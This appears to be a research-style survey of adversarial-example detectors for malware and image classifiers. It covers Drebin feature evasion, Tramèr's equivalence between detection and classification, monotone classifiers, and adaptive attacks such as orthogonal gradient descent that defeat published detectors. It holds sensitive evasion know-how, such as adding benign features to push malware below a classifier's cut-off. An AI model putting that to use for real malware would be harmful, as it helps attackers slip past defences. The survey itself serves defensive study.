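# Detecting adversarially manipulated malware instead of classifying it correctly

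## How a malware classifier is fooled and what a second detector adds

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data or running up charges on someone's phone. Antivirus programs long relied on signatures, patterns taken from known malicious files. A signature exists only after someone has caught and analysed a sample. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, describe machine learning as a way around that limit, since a trained model can label a file that no analyst has seen. Such a model, called a malware classifier, learns from a large collection of labelled files and then marks each new file as benign or malicious.

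A malware author who knows what the classifier measures can alter a malicious file so that the classifier marks it benign even though it is still harmful. Researchers call this an evasion attack and the altered file an adversarial example. One defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on manipulated files to label them correctly. Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model, the adversary detector, which scores how likely a file is to have been manipulated. If the score is high, the operator can block the file or send it for closer analysis, even when the classifier has mislabelled it.

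### How Drebin turns an app into numbers

Much of the research on this defence uses the features of Drebin, a classifier for Android apps that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented in *Drebin*. An Android app is a zipped archive, and *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes the two files in it that Drebin reads. The manifest lists the app's components, the hardware it needs and the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. The code file holds the compiled program, including its API calls (requests to the Android system, for instance to read the phone's device number) and any network addresses it might contact. Drebin reads these files without running the app, which is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis runs a program in a sealed environment and records what it does.

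Drebin turns each permission, API call, address or other item into a yes/no feature. The original study had about 545,000 features, and Drebin represents an app as a row of that many digits, with a 1 for every item the app contains and a 0 for every other. Nearly all the digits are 0. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) counted an average of 48 features per app in the same collection and 62 per malicious app.

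Training gives every feature a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points towards a benign app. To classify an app *x*, Drebin adds up the weights of the features it finds:

score(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, summed over every feature *s* present in *x*

Drebin classifies an app as malicious if its score exceeds a cut-off. It caught 94% of malicious apps when the cut-off was set so that it falsely flagged 1% of benign ones.

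FakeInstaller is a family of malicious apps that send text messages to premium-rate numbers. Its five highest-weighted features in Drebin were the API call *sendSMS* (1.12), the permission to send text messages (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57), the API call *sendTextMessage* (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50), which add up to 3.55. Suppose a hypothetical wallpaper app has all five, plus some ordinary features with negative weights totalling −1.05, and the cut-off is zero. The app scores 2.50, so Drebin marks it malicious. If its developer then adds eight harmless items of the kind found in popular benign apps, each with a weight of −0.35, the score falls to −0.30 and Drebin marks the app benign, although it still has all five features and still sends the messages.

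The same scoring method caused Drebin's ordinary mistakes, even without an attacker. Arp and colleagues found that the benign apps it wrongly flagged often contained very little typical benign content to offset their use of text messages and sensitive data. They also acknowledged that an attacker might lower the score by adding benign features, and proposed frequent retraining to limit the damage.

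Neural networks, which do not simply add up weights, have the same problem. Grosse and colleagues trained several dozen of them on the Drebin data and let a simulated attacker add up to 20 manifest entries to each malicious app but remove nothing. Most of the networks then mislabelled between 60% and 80% of the malicious apps they had previously caught.

### Feature space and problem space

The algorithm in that experiment performs a feature-space attack, meaning that it looks for a change to the row of digits that flips the label. A problem-space attack has to produce a real file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the relation between the two. If φ turns a file *z* into its features *x*, the feature-space attacker wants a change δ such that the classifier labels *x* + δ benign. The problem-space attacker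 wants a sequence of edits *T* such that the classifier labels φ(*T*(*z*)) benign and *T*(*z*) is still working malware.

It is easy to extract features from a file but hard to build a file from a chosen feature list, because many different files share one feature list and some feature lists belong to no working file. An attacker who adds a piece of code to gain one benign feature must also add whatever that code depends on, which brings in features the attacker didn't plan. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written η, so the real file's features are *x* + δ + η instead of the intended *x* + δ. The side-effect features can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually cannot work out their effect beforehand.

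Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that a real adversarial file must meet. The attacker must have the means to make the edits. The file must keep the behaviour that matters, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. The 20 added manifest entries might not survive that cleaning, since a defender could look for permissions that the app requests but never uses.

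Images are easier to alter without breaking than programs are. Park and Yener point out that pixels and program bytes are both numbers from 0 to 255, so in principle the same methods can alter either. But a picture with a slightly changed pixel is still a picture, while a program with a changed byte in its code may no longer run. However, changes to an image must be small enough that it looks the same to a human viewer. Malware authors don't face that limit when they change a list of features, because the malware only has to work, and it can work just as well with a great deal of added material.

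Experiments often set a perturbation budget, meaning the largest number of features the attacker may change. A budget makes it possible to compare defences, but it poorly describes what a malware author can do. Demontis and colleagues had built a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both versions by adding code from benign apps to real malicious apps, keeping the added code inactive. Evading the hardened version required changing more features, but the attack still succeeded every time, and in most cases the code changes took under 100 seconds per app.

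That 100% excludes apps on which the researchers' editing tool crashed. The researchers also checked only that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Their claim that the malicious behaviour survived is based on how the edits were designed. Still, the result agrees with *Android HIV* (2018), a study of repackaged malware in which Drebin's detection rate dropped from 97% to 1%.

Feature-space experiments are easier to run and far more common. Pierazzi and colleagues help in interpreting them by proving that a real evasive file can exist only if a successful change to the feature list exists. A defence that withstood every feature change open to the attacker would therefore withstand real files too. But a defence that fails on feature lists might still hold up against working apps, if nobody can build an app with the changes that beat it.

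### The rule for combining classifier and detector

Making the classifier itself more robust makes it less accurate on unmanipulated apps. In the experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, ordinary Drebin caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps before any manipulation, and the hardened version caught 4,108. Adversarial training tends to increase false alarms instead. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that a plain neural network wrongly flagged 3.13% of benign apps, while two adversarially trained versions flagged 6.45% and 9.61%.

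An adversary detector avoids retraining the classifier. Let *f* be the classifier, *g* the adversary detector and τ the threshold, which is the score above which *g* flags a file as probably manipulated. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) state the rule for combining them in *PAD*, a paper on a defence of this type:

- If *g*(*z*) is at or below τ, the label from *f* stands.
- If *g*(*z*) is above τ and *f* labels the file malicious, the file is malicious.
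- If *g*(*z*) is above τ and *f* labels the file benign, the answer is "not sure".

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe two ways to handle uncertain cases. In deferred mode, the system withholds a verdict and sends the file for further analysis, for example in a sandbox or by a human analyst. In conservative mode, it treats the file as malicious.

The table below adds a detector with τ = 0.80 to the wallpaper app example. The detector scores are invented, like the app, and the last row shows a benign but unusual app for comparison.

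| File | Classifier score | Label from *f* | Score from *g* | Deferred mode | Conservative mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper app, original | 2.50 | malicious | 0.10 | malicious | malicious |
| Wallpaper app, eight items added | −0.30 | benign | 0.92 | further analysis | malicious |
| Honest app with an odd mix of features | −1.40 | benign | 0.85 | further analysis | malicious |

The classifier caught the original app without the detector. It misclassifies the manipulated version, but the detector stops that version in both modes, even though no one has worked out what the app does. The harmless app shows the drawback of adding a detector. Conservative mode blocks any file that either model flags, so it blocks at least as many files as the classifier alone, and some of what it blocks will be harmless. Deferred mode avoids falsely accusing the harmless app's developer, but someone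 has to examine an extra file, and users are protected only if that examination gets the answer right.

How often the detector flags ordinary files depends largely on its threshold. Li and colleagues set it so that about 95% of training examples fall below it, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi flag the top 5% of a separate set of validation apps. Either way, roughly one ordinary file in twenty gets flagged when nobody is attacking. With ICNN, a neural network detector that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested, conservative mode wrongly treated 10.63% of benign apps as malicious. In deferred mode the figure was 3.24%, close to that of the plain classifier, but 5.11% of all apps received no verdict. The deferred figure is lower partly because it excludes these apps, which still need further analysis.

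### Attackers who know about the detector

The manipulated wallpaper app was the work of an unaware attacker, one who tries to fool the classifier without knowing that an adversary detector exists. (Papers usually write "oblivious".) An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and needs a file *z′* that satisfies two conditions together:

*f*(*z′*) = benign and *g*(*z′*) ≤ τ

Suppose the author of the wallpaper app learns that the detector reacts to the eight added items because they rarely occur together. A different set of additions might bring the classifier score to −0.10 and the detector score to 0.60. Both modes would then accept the app as benign, and the detector would only have made the author spend a little longer finding additions that work.

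Any file that fools the classifier and evades the detector would also have fooled the classifier on its own, so adding a detector can only narrow the attacker's choices. The dispute is over how much. An adaptive attacker may find no file that works if nearly every way of fooling the classifier also makes the file look manipulated, but if many evasive files look ordinary, the attacker can use one of those.

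Li and colleagues design their defence against attackers who know everything about both models, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Many real malware authors will know much less, so a defeat under full knowledge is a worst case and does not predict how the defence would ordinarily perform in an app store. But a defence that depends on the detector staying secret could lose its value as soon as the secret gets out.

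Two measures recur in the experiments. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the system treats as malicious. The attack success rate is the share of malicious samples that get past the whole defence after manipulation. By that definition, an attack fails if the file is deferred, at least until further analysis is done, but not every paper counts this way. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reported that the same unaware attack on a detector called DNN⁺ had a success rate of 61.37% in conservative mode and 100% in deferred mode, because in deferred mode they removed the flagged apps, 38.63% of the total, before calculating the rate.

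Attackers who don't know about the second detector make no effort to avoid it, so a low success rate among them is weak evidence that it works. Similar detectors for images have a poor record against attackers who knew how they worked. Malware might be easier to defend against, because every manipulated file must still run and do its harm, or harder, because attackers can add so much harmless material. The main open question is whether the detector still works once attackers know it is there.

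## Theory: is flagging a manipulated file easier than classifying it?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting a manipulated input is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though detection only requires recognizing that someone has tampered with it. The proof assumes that the attacker can move an input only a limited distance, as in most research on images. Malware authors work under other limits, so the proof does not carry over to them, but a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion for malware.

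### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one system that answers every input with either a label or a flag. The system is robust on an ordinary input *x* at distance *e* if it labels *x* correctly and gives every input within *e* of *x* either the correct label or a flag. A classifier alone cannot flag inputs, so to be robust it must label all of them correctly. The distance can be any measure that is the same in both directions and for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

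From any system that is robust at distance *e*, Tramèr builds a plain classifier that is robust at distance *e*/2. It treats a possibly manipulated input *x′* as follows:

1. Run the system on *x′*. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it flags *x′*, search the inputs within *e*/2 of *x′* for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

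Suppose the system is robust on *x* at distance *e*, and an attacker has moved *x* to *x′*, at most *e*/2 away. If the system accepts *x′*, its label is correct, because *x′* lies within *e* of *x*. If the system flags *x′*, the classifier searches for an accepted input within *e*/2 of *x′* and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is accepted and lies within that distance. It might find some other accepted input *s* first, but *s* is at most *e*/2 from *x′* and therefore at most *e* from *x*, so its label is also correct.

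Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every binary digit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, since two errors never turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, because after two errors the nearest valid message is the wrong one.

The reverse construction starts from a classifier that is robust at *e*/2 and flags any input that has a differently labelled input within *e*/2. If an attacker moves *x* by up to *e*, the point halfway back is within *e*/2 of both *x* and the new input. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the new input, the two labels differ and the input is flagged. But the new system also flags ordinary inputs near the boundary between two labels, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs can drop to the classifier's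 accuracy under attack.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 would take far too long to be practical, so Tramèr instead uses the result to check other people's claims. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so a strong detector implies an equally strong, if very slow, classifier trained on the same data. That slowness probably doesn't explain a large gap in performance between detectors and classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that classifiers are limited by data rather than computing time.

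Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Miller and colleagues (2019), for example, claimed that their detector had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks at distance 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector. Among defences with a mathematical guarantee, by contrast, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at one distance and the best detector had 37% at twice that distance, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

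Being allowed to flag at twice the distance still helps. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 44.8% accuracy. When the classifier could reject inputs near its decision boundary, accuracy rose to 63.4% at the same attack distance.

### Changes that cannot be undone

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, describe changes to malware as a one-way order, in which program *P* comes before *P′* if the attacker can turn *P* into *P′*. This order is not a distance, because the attacker may be unable to turn *P′* back into *P*. Off-the-shelf tools can add material to a program, for example, but removing an imported function may require source code that the attacker doesn't have. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less*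 that experiments commonly allow the attacker only to add things, because removing something might break the malware.

In Tramèr's proof, the search must be able to get back to the original input, and every input it accepts must be one the attacker could have made from that original. No search can do both if the attacker can only add features. A search that only adds features never returns to the original, and one that removes them also reaches inputs that lack some of the original's features. The detector's guarantee does not cover those inputs. Palumbo and colleagues, who reuse the construction, formally require that every permitted change be reversible.

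An example shows that the theorem itself fails here, not only its proof. Suppose there are two features, *a* and *b*. A benign app has only *a*, a malicious app has only *b*, and someone may add features to either. A system that labels {*a*} benign and {*b*} malicious and flags {*a*, *b*} is perfectly robust. But a classifier that must label every app can't be robust to even one addition, because {*a*, *b*} could have come from either app.

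### When only malware is manipulated

That example works only because someone might manipulate the benign app. Honest developers rarely have a reason to make their apps look malicious. If only malware is manipulated, {*a*, *b*} must have come from the malicious app, and a classifier can label it malicious.

The general version of this argument is this report's own. Take any classifier *f* and adversary detector *g* with threshold τ, and define a single classifier *h*:

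*h*(*z*) = malicious if *f*(*z*) = malicious or *g*(*z*) > τ, and benign otherwise

This is conservative mode written as one model. The model *h* labels a manipulated file benign exactly when the file gets past both *f* and *g*. So *h* withstands the same changes as the pair, whether they add, remove or rewrite material, without a slow search or any loss of distance. Compared with *f* alone, it also misclassifies the benign files that *f* would have passed and *g* flags.

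Suppose a system receives 1,000 ordinary benign files and 100 malicious files that an adaptive attacker has manipulated. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | *f* alone | *f* and *g*, deferred mode | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files accepted as benign | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Malicious files sent for analysis | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Benign files called malicious | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign files sent for analysis | 0 | 40 | 0 |

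Conversely, anyone who has a robust classifier also has a robust adversary detector. Suppose someone trains a robust classifier from scratch that misses 10 of the 100 manipulated files and wrongly flags 50 of the 1,000 benign ones. If an operator keeps *f* and uses the new model as *g*, at most 10 malicious files will get past the pair, and *g* will flag at most 50 benign files.

This gives malware research a stricter version of Tramèr's check. A paper that reported the results in the table would in effect be claiming a classifier that stops 90% of adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The natural comparison is with the best hardened classifier at the same 5%, not with *f* at 1%. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, the ICNN system in conservative mode wrongly blocked more benign apps than either of their adversarially trained classifiers did.

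There is also a minimum error rate for any *g* that reads only the features *f* reads. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 benign apps have feature lists that a malware author could reach by adding features to a working malicious app. For each of those lists, the system must either stop the benign app or let the malware through. To stop malware no matter which features its author adds, *f* and *g* together would have to stop at least 3% of benign apps.

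Gimenez and colleagues describe such completely robust systems in terms of monotone classifiers, whose malware score never falls when a feature is added or increased. If the attacker can only add or increase features, a monotone classifier is robust no matter how much the attacker adds. They also prove that any classifier whose verdict no permitted change can switch from malicious to benign is equivalent to a monotone one under a suitable recoding of the features. This result covers any fully robust combination of *f* and *g*, since *h* is itself a classifier.

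A monotone version of Drebin would have no negative weights, so adding the eight harmless items to the wallpaper app would not have lowered its score. But a legitimate messaging app's ordinary content couldn't offset its text-message features either. This restriction can make a classifier much less accurate. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone malware classifier by Incer and colleagues (2018) that lost about 13% in detection rate. Gimenez and colleagues tested decision-tree models on 40 features of Windows programs, chosen because attackers would find them hard to change. The ordinary model withstood attacks on 99% of samples and the monotone one on 100%, but the monotone model scored only 76.2% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. The researchers used a fixed set of eight attacks, so the ordinary model might do worse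 against an attacker who targeted it specifically. The monotone model's guarantee also covers attacks the researchers didn't try, as long as they were right about which features an attacker can't reduce.

How much performance a monotone classifier loses on unmanipulated apps may depend on how it represents them. Herzog and colleagues built a monotone system called MalSets, which encodes the text of each feature separately and keeps the largest values across all of them, so adding features cannot lower those values. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it, and it matched the best existing detectors on unmanipulated apps. They did not consider attacks that remove or disguise features. Those attacks matter because *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers had the best guarantees against insertions, but models trained against both insertions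 and deletions held up better against an unrestricted attacker.

When a change can be reversed, such as swapping one system call for an equivalent one, the defender can also convert every program to a common form before classifying it. The classifier then gives the original and altered versions the same answer if both reduce to the same form, as *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) points out for software that identifies a program's author.

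### What a separate detector can still add

Adversary detectors can still be useful despite the equivalence between *h* and the pair, but any advantage has to come from something other than flagging itself.

One possible source of the benefit is evidence that the classifier never sees. If *f* reads an app's permissions and *g* monitors its behavior in a sandbox, *h* is still a single classifier, but it has much more information than *f*. The 3% minimum in the example no longer applies, because an honest app and a malicious one can have the same permissions and behave differently. A fair comparison would be with a classifier trained on both permissions and sandbox behavior. If that classifier did just as well, the benefit would come from the sandbox evidence, not from flagging files instead of classifying them.

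Deferring a file can also do less harm than wrongly blocking it. In the table, *h* wrongly blocks 40 more benign files than *f* does, while deferred mode sends 110 files for analysis. If one wrongly blocked file is as bad as 50 sandbox runs, the extra blocks are as bad as 2,000 runs, compared with 110 for the deferrals. Deferred mode is then clearly the better choice, provided the analysis gets the right answer, though the balance also depends on how rare malware is.

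*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how the theoretical benefit shrinks when the system must correctly label inputs that the attacker has changed only a little and may flag only the rest. If it may flag every changed input, it needs a classifier that is robust at *e*/2, as in Tramèr's result. If it must correctly label every input changed by up to *e*/2, the theorem requires a classifier robust at 3*e*/4. If it may flag nothing, the benefit disappears. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) found that, for problems with two labels, an option to abstain improves robustness only if performance on ordinary inputs gets worse, however the designer chooses which inputs to abstain on.

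An operator can also add, retrain or switch off the detector *g* without touching a classifier that already works, whereas hardening Drebin directly made it miss more malware even without an attack. The equivalence shows only that a good classifier and detector together form a good classifier. It doesn't show which is easier to train, so training a separate detector might be the easiest way to get a robust classifier.

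### Guarantees for systems that may abstain

Some theorems guarantee good results for systems that can decline to answer. The best known is in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). The attacker may know everything about the classifier and change an input by any amount, which suits malware better than allowing only small changes. But the theorem assumes the system sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

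The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. The true labelling rule is one of the candidates by assumption, so if the classifier were still getting many accepted inputs wrong, the search would not have stopped. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs because they resemble the training data, on which every rule it uses agrees with the classifier.

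The batch is essential because an attacker who finds one mistake in a fixed system can submit the same input repeatedly, and no single copy will look unusual. In a batch, the copies form a suspicious cluster. An app store that reviews each day's submissions together could detect such a cluster.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d* of the type of rule, which is the largest number of inputs that rules of that type can label in every possible way. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of test inputs that the system accepts and mislabels is, with high probability, at most about

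√(2*d* · log₂(2*n*) / *n*)

and the same limit applies to the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, each is at most about 6%. But a linear rule over Drebin's 545,000 features has a VC dimension of 545,001, and getting the limit down to 5% would take about 15 billion labelled apps. This is a worst-case figure and real data may be much kinder, but the theorem promises nothing useful for Drebin as it stands.

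It also assumes that some rule of the chosen type labels every input correctly. That assumption fails whenever a harmless app and a harmful app have the same feature list. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available rule is wrong 1% of the time, the lowest combined rate of errors and rejections that any method can guarantee is at least on the order of 10%.

The one-sided argument for malware also applies here. An operator could treat every rejected file as malicious and still have a guarantee, with the rejected benign files counted as false positives. In that case, access to the batch makes the theorem possible, and abstaining is only a convenient way to use the batch.

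Results in practice are mixed. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a neural-network version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10, it kept only 14.5% accuracy, and its best setting rejected nothing. Their own method, which also combines rejection with access to the test inputs, kept 73.9%, but it was designed for small changes to images, so that result is weak evidence about malware.

Later work considers files that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In a model introduced by Goel and colleagues, an attacker inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the system is penalized for every wrong label but only for abstentions on ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the best possible guarantees for this model. If the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs,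 then with *d* = 10 and a million inputs it makes at most about 480 mistakes and abstains on an average of no more than two ordinary inputs. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the attacker must choose all the insertions in advance, it can keep both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to the order of √(*dT*) for *T* inputs, or roughly 3,000 each in this example. Against an attacker who reacts to the system's answers, the guarantee for linear rules includes the fifth power of the number of features, which makes it meaningless for Drebin.

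These results also require the system to learn the true label after each prediction. In deferred malware defence, analysis reveals the true labels of the files that the system flagged, but a malicious file that it accepted may go unnoticed for months.

A guarantee of this kind may not exist for every task. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following: a defence that answers correctly or flags the attack, or a single attack that fools every defender of limited computing power with inputs that look ordinary. The result assumes that the winning side has roughly the square of its opponent's computing power. They also used public-key encryption to construct a task on which the attacker wins. Nobody has shown which of the two holds for malware.

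## The record of adversarial-example detectors in image classification

No one has proved whether an adversary detector can withstand attackers who know about it, so the evidence comes from experiments. Many of the best-known experiments use images. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly published detectors that caught nearly every attack in their own tests, and others have then evaded them with attacks designed for each detector.

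### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise manipulated images. Three used principal component analysis, which splits an image into patterns ranked by how much they vary across the training data. Two used other statistical tests, and two checked whether the classifier's label stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

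The experiments involved attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is an unaware attacker, as defined above, and a perfect-knowledge attacker is an adaptive attacker with full access to both models. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, finds images that defeat the substitute, and tries them on the real system.

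Several detectors had trouble even when the attacker didn't know about them. One detector, which used the activity in the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. A test that compared whole batches of images missed the attack even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested by using attacks adapted to each one. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. They measured robustness by how much an attacker had to change an image, since a large enough change becomes visible. One defence retrained the classifier with an extra class for manipulated images, and it caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST that didn't account for it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the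 original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the trained model secret hardly helped. Attackers without access to it still succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than an unprotected classifier required.

One of the detectors worked on MNIST only because of a quirk in the data. It relied on patterns that barely vary among ordinary digits but appeared to an unusual degree in manipulated ones. Those patterns lie mostly at the edges of the image, which are almost always blank in ordinary digits and where standard attacks leave faint marks. The difference between ordinary and manipulated images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

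The detector that held up best switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the network's answers vary too much. The first adaptive attack on it largely failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, which made it look moderately robust. Carlini and Wagner concluded that their attack's objective had guided the search poorly. They replaced it with one that required the image to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible.

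### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and weakened all of them. Five of the thirteen included a detector, four for images and one for speech recordings.

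One image detector adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. It catches standard attacks easily because they tend to produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two labels or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked picture until the classifier gave it similar scores. Once they also accounted for the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images. Copying the inner-layer activity of an ordinary image defeated a second detector, with a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10.

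A third defence combined a noise test with a count of the steps needed to change an image's label. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a sum of four objectives, which was very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead started from a confidently mislabelled image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both tests. This attack cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, again with no detections.

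The fourth, which uses adversarial training to train a separate detector for each class, did better. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues thought a stronger attack was unlikely to push these figures much lower. But 37% was still lower than the accuracy ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

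They concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. Language-model agents may change that, and the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether these agents can break published image defences on their own.

### Three ways to attack two models at once

The traditional way to fool *f* and evade *g* together is to combine both aims in a weighted sum and search the permitted changes for the image *x′* that minimises it:

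*L*(*f*, *x′*, *t*) + λ · *g*(*x′*)

Here *t* is the label the attacker wants, which for malware would be "benign". The loss *L* is small when *f* gives *x′* that label, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector flags it. If λ is too large, the image evades the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly.

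*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure perturbation waste, because the attacker uses the permitted change on a model that is already fooled. Tuning λ may not fix this, since a value that works at the start of the search may be wrong by the end.

The attacker can avoid the weight by alternating between the two aims. At each step, the attacker checks whether *f* already gives the label *t*. If it doesn't, the next change targets the classifier, and if it does, the detector. However, fooling the two models often requires opposing changes, so each step may undo the one before.

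The orthogonal method adjusts each step to prevent this. Let *a* be the direction that fools the classifier fastest and *b* the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. When working on the classifier, the attacker moves along

*a* − (*a*·*b* / *b*·*b*) *b*

which removes the part of *a* that affects the detector. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−0.6, 0.8). A step along *a* makes one unit of progress against the classifier but sets the attacker back 0.6 against the detector. The adjusted step is (0.64, 0.48). It makes 0.64 units of progress against the classifier and, for small steps, leaves the detector's score where it was. If *a* and *b* lie along the same line, as when they point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left of the step.

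Bryniarski and colleagues tried the alternating and orthogonal methods on four published detectors. In the middle three columns below, each pixel can change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector's false positive rate is set at 5%. In the last column, each pixel can change by up to 0.031 (8/255), but the false positive rate is set at 50%.

| Detector and what it looks for | Success of the designers' own tests | Alternating | Orthogonal | Orthogonal, larger change, 50% false positives |
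|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot: signs of weaknesses planted to lure attackers | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis: unusual activity inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector: disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| SPAM: odd relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 62% |

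With the larger change and 5% false positives, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time on all four detectors. The SPAM result is for a rebuilt version that replaces the original decision rule with a neural network. Neither attack was always better. In another setting, the simpler alternating attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack on Dense Layer Analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues advised against applying their method blindly to new defences.

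### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

These attacks have become standard tests for new detectors. *GeoDetect* (2026), for example, uses weighted and alternating attacks to test its detector for models that link images with text. Some recent detectors do better than those of 2021, but no detector in the results below provides reliable protection on its own.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector called RLT that checks whether a classifier's layers are consistent with one another. It separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from standard attacks almost perfectly. RLT stopped the orthogonal attack on 33.7% of images, with changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 13.8% for an earlier detector called BEYOND and 0% for the four in the table. A weighted attack was more effective against RLT, which stopped it on 21% to 23% of images.

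Yun and colleagues also found that fooling the classifier and evading one of RLT's two component tests nearly always required moving in opposing directions. The typical cosine between the two directions was −0.76, where −1 would mean exact opposition. By the formula above, an orthogonal step would still keep about 42% of its progress against the classifier, so this conflict slows an attacker but does not block the attack.

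Pairing RLT with an adversarially trained classifier raised the share of stopped attacks to about 93%. The classifier probably accounts for most of the improvement, because BEYOND, which works quite differently, went from 19% to 93% at a false positive rate of 25% when it was paired with the same kind of classifier. The figures leave out images that the classifier mislabelled before any attack. By Tramèr's argument, if a system were this good against every attack, there would also be a classifier about as good against changes half as large. Yun and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

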